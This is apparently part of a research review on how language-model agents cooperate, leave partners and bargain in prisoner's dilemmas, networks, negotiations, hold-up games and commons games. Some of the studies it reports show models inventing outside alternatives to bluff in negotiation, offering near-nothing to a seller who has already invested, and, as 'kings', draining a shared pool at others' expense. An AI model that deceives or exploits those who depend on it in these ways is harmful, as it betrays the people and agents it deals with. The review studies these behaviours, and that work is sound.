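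## Language-model agents that can leave

Unlike the reinforcement learners in the earlier experiments, which learned all their behavior from the game, a language model starts with behavior it learned from predicting text and from later training to follow instructions and solve problems. In the experiments described here, the model's weights stay fixed during play. It reads the rules and a record of past rounds, then chooses its move. If it leaves a defector, it may be following a hint in its instructions, copying what people do in similar stories, or working out that leaving would raise its score.

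Models differ greatly in how much they cooperate to begin with. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that every model tested on the prisoner's dilemma either cooperated far more than people do or did not cooperate at all. Cooperation rates in human experiments range from 20% to 50%, and a simple reinforcement learner cooperated in 42% of rounds.

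Newer models also behave differently from older ones. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told language models to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas, each played once. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B, all from 2025, almost always defected. Most studies of leaving have used small models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not hold for current models.

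### Leaving a match under a budget of rounds

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) ran tournaments in which six players met in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Either player could end a match after any round and go on to the next opponent. Each match had a maximum length, and each player's budget of rounds for the whole tournament was too small to play every match in full. All six players ran on the same model, either Qwen3 14b, Phi4 reasoning or Cogito 14b.

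The budget gives players a reason to leave a few bad partners, but not many. Suppose a player has five opponents, a match can last ten rounds, and the budget is 40 rounds. A player who leaves one defector after a single round can still play all 40 rounds by spending the other 39 with the remaining four opponents, if they stay. If it leaves two defectors after one round each, it can play at most 32 rounds.

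Tonini and Galke compared three kinds of tournament. In the first, everybody played everybody and tried to get the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three competed, and players met only members of the other team. In the third, the teams competed but players also met their own teammates. The table shows how often players cooperated over all rounds, with the rate for the first round of a match in brackets.

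| Model | No teams | Teams, opponents only | Teams, opponents and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito 14b | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

These figures do not show the effect of the exit option, because players could leave in all three tournaments. Tonini and Galke do not report how often players left. They decline to compare scores because players who can leave do not all play the same number of rounds. A tournament with the same budget, but where players could not end a match early, would isolate the effect.

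The differences between the columns have other possible causes. The instructions changed along with the opponents, from maximizing a personal score to maximizing the group's score or both scores. Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated more in the last tournament mainly because they cooperated with teammates. The prompt hid an opponent's identity only in the first round, so players could have left rivals and stayed with teammates. We cannot tell whether any did without counts of who left whom.

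The payoffs are also uncertain. The paper's payoff table gives each player 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector, while its sample prompt gives 1 and 0. The models could respond only to the payoffs in the prompt. Replacing a round of mutual defection with one of mutual cooperation gains a player 2 points under the prompt's payoffs and 3 under the table's, so the table's payoffs would give a player a stronger reason to leave.

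In eight of the nine cases, the models cooperated more often in the first round, with an unknown opponent, than over all rounds. In the ninth, the rates were equal. The learners that Russell and colleagues trained without information about new partners did the reverse. Cooperating readily with strangers leaves the models open to hit-and-run players. If 61% of strangers cooperate in the first round, as Cogito's players did in the tournament without teams, a hit-and-run player averages about 3.4 points a round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation. The tournament limited this gain, since such a player would run out of opponents after five rounds.

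### Cutting ties in a network

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) let agents change their partners one link at a time. Eight agents started with $1.00 each and played 16 rounds. Cooperating cost an agent 5 cents per neighbor and gave each neighbor 10 cents. After each round, the simulation randomly picked either a neighbor the agent could drop or a stranger it could add, and the agent decided after seeing the other's last move. The study appeared online in September 2026 but comes from an October 2025 workshop, and it uses small, free models (Llama3, Mistral, Gemma3 and Phi3).

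When two agents ran on each model, the Mistral agents cooperated in 94% to 100% of decisions, depending on the starting network. The rates were 87% to 97% for Llama3, 44% to 81% for Gemma3, and 28% to 37% for Phi3.

Fardnia and colleagues do not report whom the agents dropped, but the number of links gives some idea. In the densest network, agents ended up with 6.5 of 7 possible neighbors on average, so only 2 of the 28 possible links were missing. The two Phi3 agents must have kept nearly all their partners, although they cooperated only 28% of the time. In the sparsest network, the average number of neighbors rose from 2.5 to 5, which left 8 links missing. The others could therefore have avoided the Phi3 agents to some extent, but we cannot tell whether they did.

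When all eight agents ran on the same model, Mistral's and Llama3's networks tended to grow denser, while Gemma3's thinned out. We would expect this if agents kept cooperators and dropped defectors. But the agents were instructed to decide "based on a neighbor's previous action", which comes close to suggesting Out-for-Tat. They also had no reason to drop a cooperator, because they could partner with every other agent and each cooperating neighbor was worth the same 10 cents a round.

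The sparsest network produced the most cooperation overall, which Fardnia and colleagues attribute to its random structure. The cost of cooperating may matter too. An agent with 6.25 neighbors, the starting average in the densest network, pays about 31 cents a round to cooperate. If all its neighbors defect, its dollar covers three rounds of cooperation, after which the rules force it to defect. With 2.5 neighbors, the dollar lasts eight rounds.

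The instructions also affected how often agents cooperated, from 65% of the time with neutral instructions to 89% when told to maximize their own wealth and 93% when told to maximize everyone's. Defecting always earns an agent more within a round, so the agents told to maximize their own wealth may have cooperated because they expected neighbors to respond to defection, or because they misjudged the game.

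### Reputation and isolation

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of language-model agents isolating defectors. In its system, RepuNet, each agent writes an assessment of its partner after a meeting and scores it from −1 to 1. The agent can also gossip about the partner, and decides whether to keep a link for future meetings. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, started with no links. The researchers described some of them as caring about the group and others as self-interested.

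In a prisoner's dilemma with the 5-3-1-0 payoffs, agents with RepuNet ended up cooperating 93% of the time. Without it, they cooperated 9% of the time, although they could still form links. Removing only gossip left cooperation at 90%, but removing reputations while keeping gossip lowered it to 46%. Agents that cooperated more had better reputations. In snapshots from one of the five runs, cooperators formed a tight cluster and agents with low reputations were at the edge.

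These agents dropped defectors, but it is unclear how much that contributed to cooperation. RepuNet also has agents track how others see them, which might make them cooperate even if nobody could cut a link. Ren and colleagues did not test reputations with fixed links, which would separate the two effects. They also do not report whether agents ever left a cooperator.

Gossip may do little to warn others about defectors. In another of Ren and colleagues' scenarios, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving program, and about 90% of gossip was positive. The researchers contrast this with human gossip.

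Agents can also leave a whole group. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents choose before each round between a group whose members can punish and reward one another and a group where nobody can. A cooperator might join the first group for protection from free-riders, while a free-rider might join the second to avoid punishment. Agents can therefore choose the rules they play under, but not their partners.

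### Looking for a better partner

An agent can leave a partner for a better one only if it learns that the other is better. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model give arithmetic questions to one of two peers in each of 50 rounds. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The model was not told these rates but saw how often each peer had succeeded so far. The researchers ran the experiment 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

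All three models usually settled on one peer within a few rounds, and in many runs they stayed with the worse one throughout. The gap between the peers was small enough that even a chooser who tried each 25 times would favor the worse one about one time in five, but the models mostly did not try both. A standard algorithm that gives extra weight to options it has tried less often chose the better peer far more reliably.

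Telling models to explore did not solve the problem. In the larger experiments, models told to explore often did worse than models that picked peers at random.

These peers were not playing a social dilemma, so none could defect. The result still affects how we should interpret experiments on leaving, because a language model that stays with a cooperative partner may look loyal when it has never tested the alternatives. A model may also stay with a poor partner after the first few rounds happened to go well.

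Models may also choose partners for reasons unrelated to performance. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) held candidates' abilities equal and varied only their described personalities. Agents mostly picked a few personality types and almost never picked extraverted, agreeable or balanced candidates. Conscientious agents mostly chose vigilant and open agents over other conscientious ones. In studies of people, by contrast, agreeableness is among the personality traits that best predict team performance. If language models choose partners from descriptions, they may overlook good cooperators before playing a round with them.

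### New partners every round

*CoopEval* compares several ways of helping language models cooperate. It rescales the scores in each dilemma so that 0 means everybody defected and 1 means everybody cooperated, then averages them across six contestants. Gemini 3 Flash took part twice, with and without extended reasoning.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Play once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
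| Keep the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New random partner each round, with that partner's recent record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| New random partner each round, with a longer chain of records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Hand the decision to a mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Sign a contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the results when models that score well make up a growing share of the population, as they might if users kept switching to the most successful ones. When the game is played once, this eliminates GPT-4o, the only model that cooperated much.

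Tewolde and colleagues conclude that cooperation between lasting partners "deteriorates drastically when co-players vary". The fall from 0.59 to 0.32 or 0.23 supports this, and it occurred even though players could see a new partner's past moves. But the program changed everyone's partner at random, so no model could keep a good partner or refuse a bad one. The comparison therefore measures the effect of having a lasting partner, as random matching did in the experiments with reinforcement learners, rather than the effect of being free to leave.

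The drop also differs from the results in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, where shuffling partners sharply lowered cooperation among people but not among the models. The models in *CoopEval* were mostly stronger and were instructed to maximize their own points. One or both differences may explain why they responded more like people.

Models cooperated less with strangers who had cooperated in the previous round than with strangers who had no record yet. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against strangers who had just defected. Sorting would be difficult among such agents, because new partners would not treat a player with a history of cooperation better than an unknown one.

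Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the models had trouble interpreting records, which would explain why longer records made things worse. The researchers also gave the models no way to agree on what a defection in an agent's record should mean. Tewolde cautions that other versions of the same arrangements might rank differently.

Contracts and mediators worked better, and neither requires anyone to leave. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Under a contract, both players could agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must give that partner 2 points. The defector would then end up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is best whatever the other player does. A mediator could instead promise to cooperate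 for both players if both hand over their decision, and to defect for a player who does so alone. If one player accepts, the other gets 2 points by accepting too and at most 1 by refusing.

The models proposed and voted on these terms. In this experiment, every player who turned down a contract faced the same game without one. If one player could go elsewhere, it might refuse any contract that did not give it a larger share.

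### Using an alternative as leverage

A negotiator with a good alternative can ask for more, though the outside-option principle requires the alternative to be better than the deal on offer. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this in *LLM Rationalis?*. A buyer and a seller, both running on the same model, negotiated the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. When neither side was favored, people given this task typically agreed on $230,000.

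The researchers then strengthened one or both sides by giving them a better alternative and less time pressure, or weakened them with a worse alternative and more time pressure. The table gives median prices in thousands of dollars from conversations in which the models also knew about the house and its neighborhood.

| Situation | Price we would expect | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
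|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | High | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | Low | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Strong buyer | Low | 230 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Weak buyer | High | 233.8 | 235 | 225 | 233.8 |

Two of the models reached the same price in all four situations. With o4-mini, a weak seller got a much better price than a strong one. Only GPT-4.1-mini's prices moved in the expected direction, and only when the buyer's position changed. The outside-option principle does not fully explain these results, since the weaker side was also under more time pressure, which should have lowered its share even if neither side had a useful alternative. Because outside options and time pressure changed together, we cannot tell which one a model failed to use.

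The models sometimes made up alternatives. In the neutral version, o4-mini did so in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people. This suggests that the models can treat an alternative as a threat, even though they made little use of the real ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but all four models tested were small ones from 2024 and 2025.

### Foreseeing that one will be trapped

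Recent frontier models can reason very accurately about bargaining power. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, studied a seller who can spend $8,000 adapting a product to one buyer. This raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but nobody else would pay anything for the adapted product. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer only $1,000, and the seller does better by accepting and losing $7,000 than by refusing and losing $8,000. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A seller who foresees it does not adapt the product, so the pair loses the $4,000 that adapting would have added after costs.

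Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each told to maximize its own side's profit, played this game under several kinds of contract. The table shows how often sellers invested, alongside results from Hoppe and Schmitz's earlier experiment on people.

| What the contract allows after the seller's decision | People who invested | Agents that invested |
|---|---|---|
| No contract, so the buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
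| The sale takes place at $15,000 whatever the seller did | 23.4% | 0% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000, or there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer its own price instead | 67.2% | 0% |

The third contract protects the seller because the buyer can get the product only by paying $15,000, which is worthwhile only if the seller has adapted it. In theory, the last contract removes that protection because the buyer can ignore the agreed price and offer almost nothing. Many people still invested under it, but no agent did.

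When Yao and colleagues told buyer agents that the seller had already invested, none offered more than $1,000 for a product worth $22,000. This is close to exploiting a captive partner, but it did not happen in the games themselves because no seller put itself in that position.

Removing the instruction to maximize profit did not change any investment decision. At a lower option price, where the buyer would buy even an unadapted product, all 48 sellers declined to adapt, so the models were not simply investing whenever they saw an option contract.

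In another test, a buyer agent could invest before trading with an automated seller. Opus and Sol invested only when they had the power to set the price, and they chose the most profitable level in all 768 decisions. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, lost money when they had that power. Luna usually offered far more than the lowest price the seller would have accepted.

These were one-time games with every payoff stated, so the agents had no relationship to protect. Adding a second buyer would test whether an exit solves the problem. If the second buyer would pay $15,000 for the adapted product, the first would have to match that, and the seller could invest and make a $7,000 profit. If the second buyer would pay less than $8,000, the seller would still do better not to invest.

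### Partners with no way out

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave some language-model agents power over others that could not leave. Four agents shared a pool of $120, and whatever they left in it doubled after each round, up to the original amount. The pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. In one version, each agent could take up to $30, and all four moved at the same time. In another, a "boss" had the same limit but moved last, after seeing what the others took. In a third, a "king" moved last and could take everything that was left.

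When the agents were equal, five of the six models for which Borah gives full results kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. With a king, only GPT-4o did. The pool survived in two of five runs with o3 and in none with GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B or o4-mini. Total earnings fell by 68% on average. Moving last was enough to cause damage, since the share of runs in which the pool survived fell by about half even with a boss.

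Kings running on GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what was left to them, and the pool lasted only one round. Much of this was poor judgment, because a king who empties the pool also ends its own income. In one run with GPT-4o, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, which is closer to what the power view predicts of a patient agent.

The other three agents could not leave in any version, so the experiment shows how some models treat partners who are stuck with them, but not whether an exit option would protect those partners. Letting them move to another pool would test that. Borah's models date from 2026 or earlier. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 shows that newer models do not always treat partners less harshly or plan further ahead.

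### Ending a conversation

Some language models can leave a conversation. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) gave models three ways to leave: a tool they could call, a phrase they could write, and a question asking whether they wanted to leave. When models continued real conversations, they left 0.28% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and method, or an estimated 0.06% to 7% after a correction for false alarms. Attempts to trick models into breaking their rules made them refuse less but leave more. Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to leave in extreme cases of persistent abuse, mainly as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI systems (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, 2025). These exits do not test sorting, because leaving does not lead the model to another partner. They show what a model prefers to get away from, but not whether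 it would leave for a cooperator, for a more valuable partner, or to avoid retaliation.

### Behavior from text and behavior from rewards

A language model may cooperate because its training text contains many descriptions of people cooperating, or because it was trained to be helpful. Neither kind of training gives it a reason to change its behavior when it gains the option to leave, but a Q-learner will eventually stop cooperating if leaving or defecting brings higher rewards.

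Yao and colleagues come closest to separating these explanations. They changed the payoffs so that the textbook answer was wrong, and showed that two frontier models followed the stated payoffs. Unlike agents that learn by reward, the models worked out the answer in advance from complete rules. They could respond to a new exit at once, while a Q-learner might need thousands of episodes to discover it. But when a partner's quality is unknown, a model has to find it out by trying, and even GPT-5 did this badly in the experiment by Choi and colleagues.

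Whether a current model would leave a cooperative partner may depend on how clearly it is shown the payoff from leaving. A strong model told to maximize its own payoff would probably switch to the better partner if it were given a list of the payoffs, but it might never try the alternative if it had only its own experience to go on.

People do not fit either pattern well. In Nottingham, some gave up money to leave a partner who had contributed slightly less. In the hold-up game, many invested even though the buyer could have taken almost everything. These studies suggest that fairness and trust affect both when people leave and how they treat someone who cannot. The frontier agents showed no such restraint when Yao and colleagues told them that a seller had invested.

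Even if models and people cooperated at similar rates, they might leave for different reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared a group of agents with people playing the prisoner's dilemma in a fixed network. Cooperation among the agents fell early and then stabilized, as it did among people, but individual agents responded to their neighbors differently from people and varied less from one another. Options that help people cooperate can also make models cooperate less. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, the option to punish lowered final contributions to a common pool in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible, although it raises contributions among people.

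The two kinds of behavior are also becoming harder to tell apart, because companies now train many models partly by rewarding them for solving problems. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier findings that such reasoning models cooperate less, but in their own experiments recent models without extended reasoning defected just as consistently. They suspect that these models learned from text written by reasoning models. None of these experiments trained a language model with rewards over many games in which it could leave its partner, so they cannot show whether such training would make it sort, abandon weaker partners or exploit those that cannot leave.
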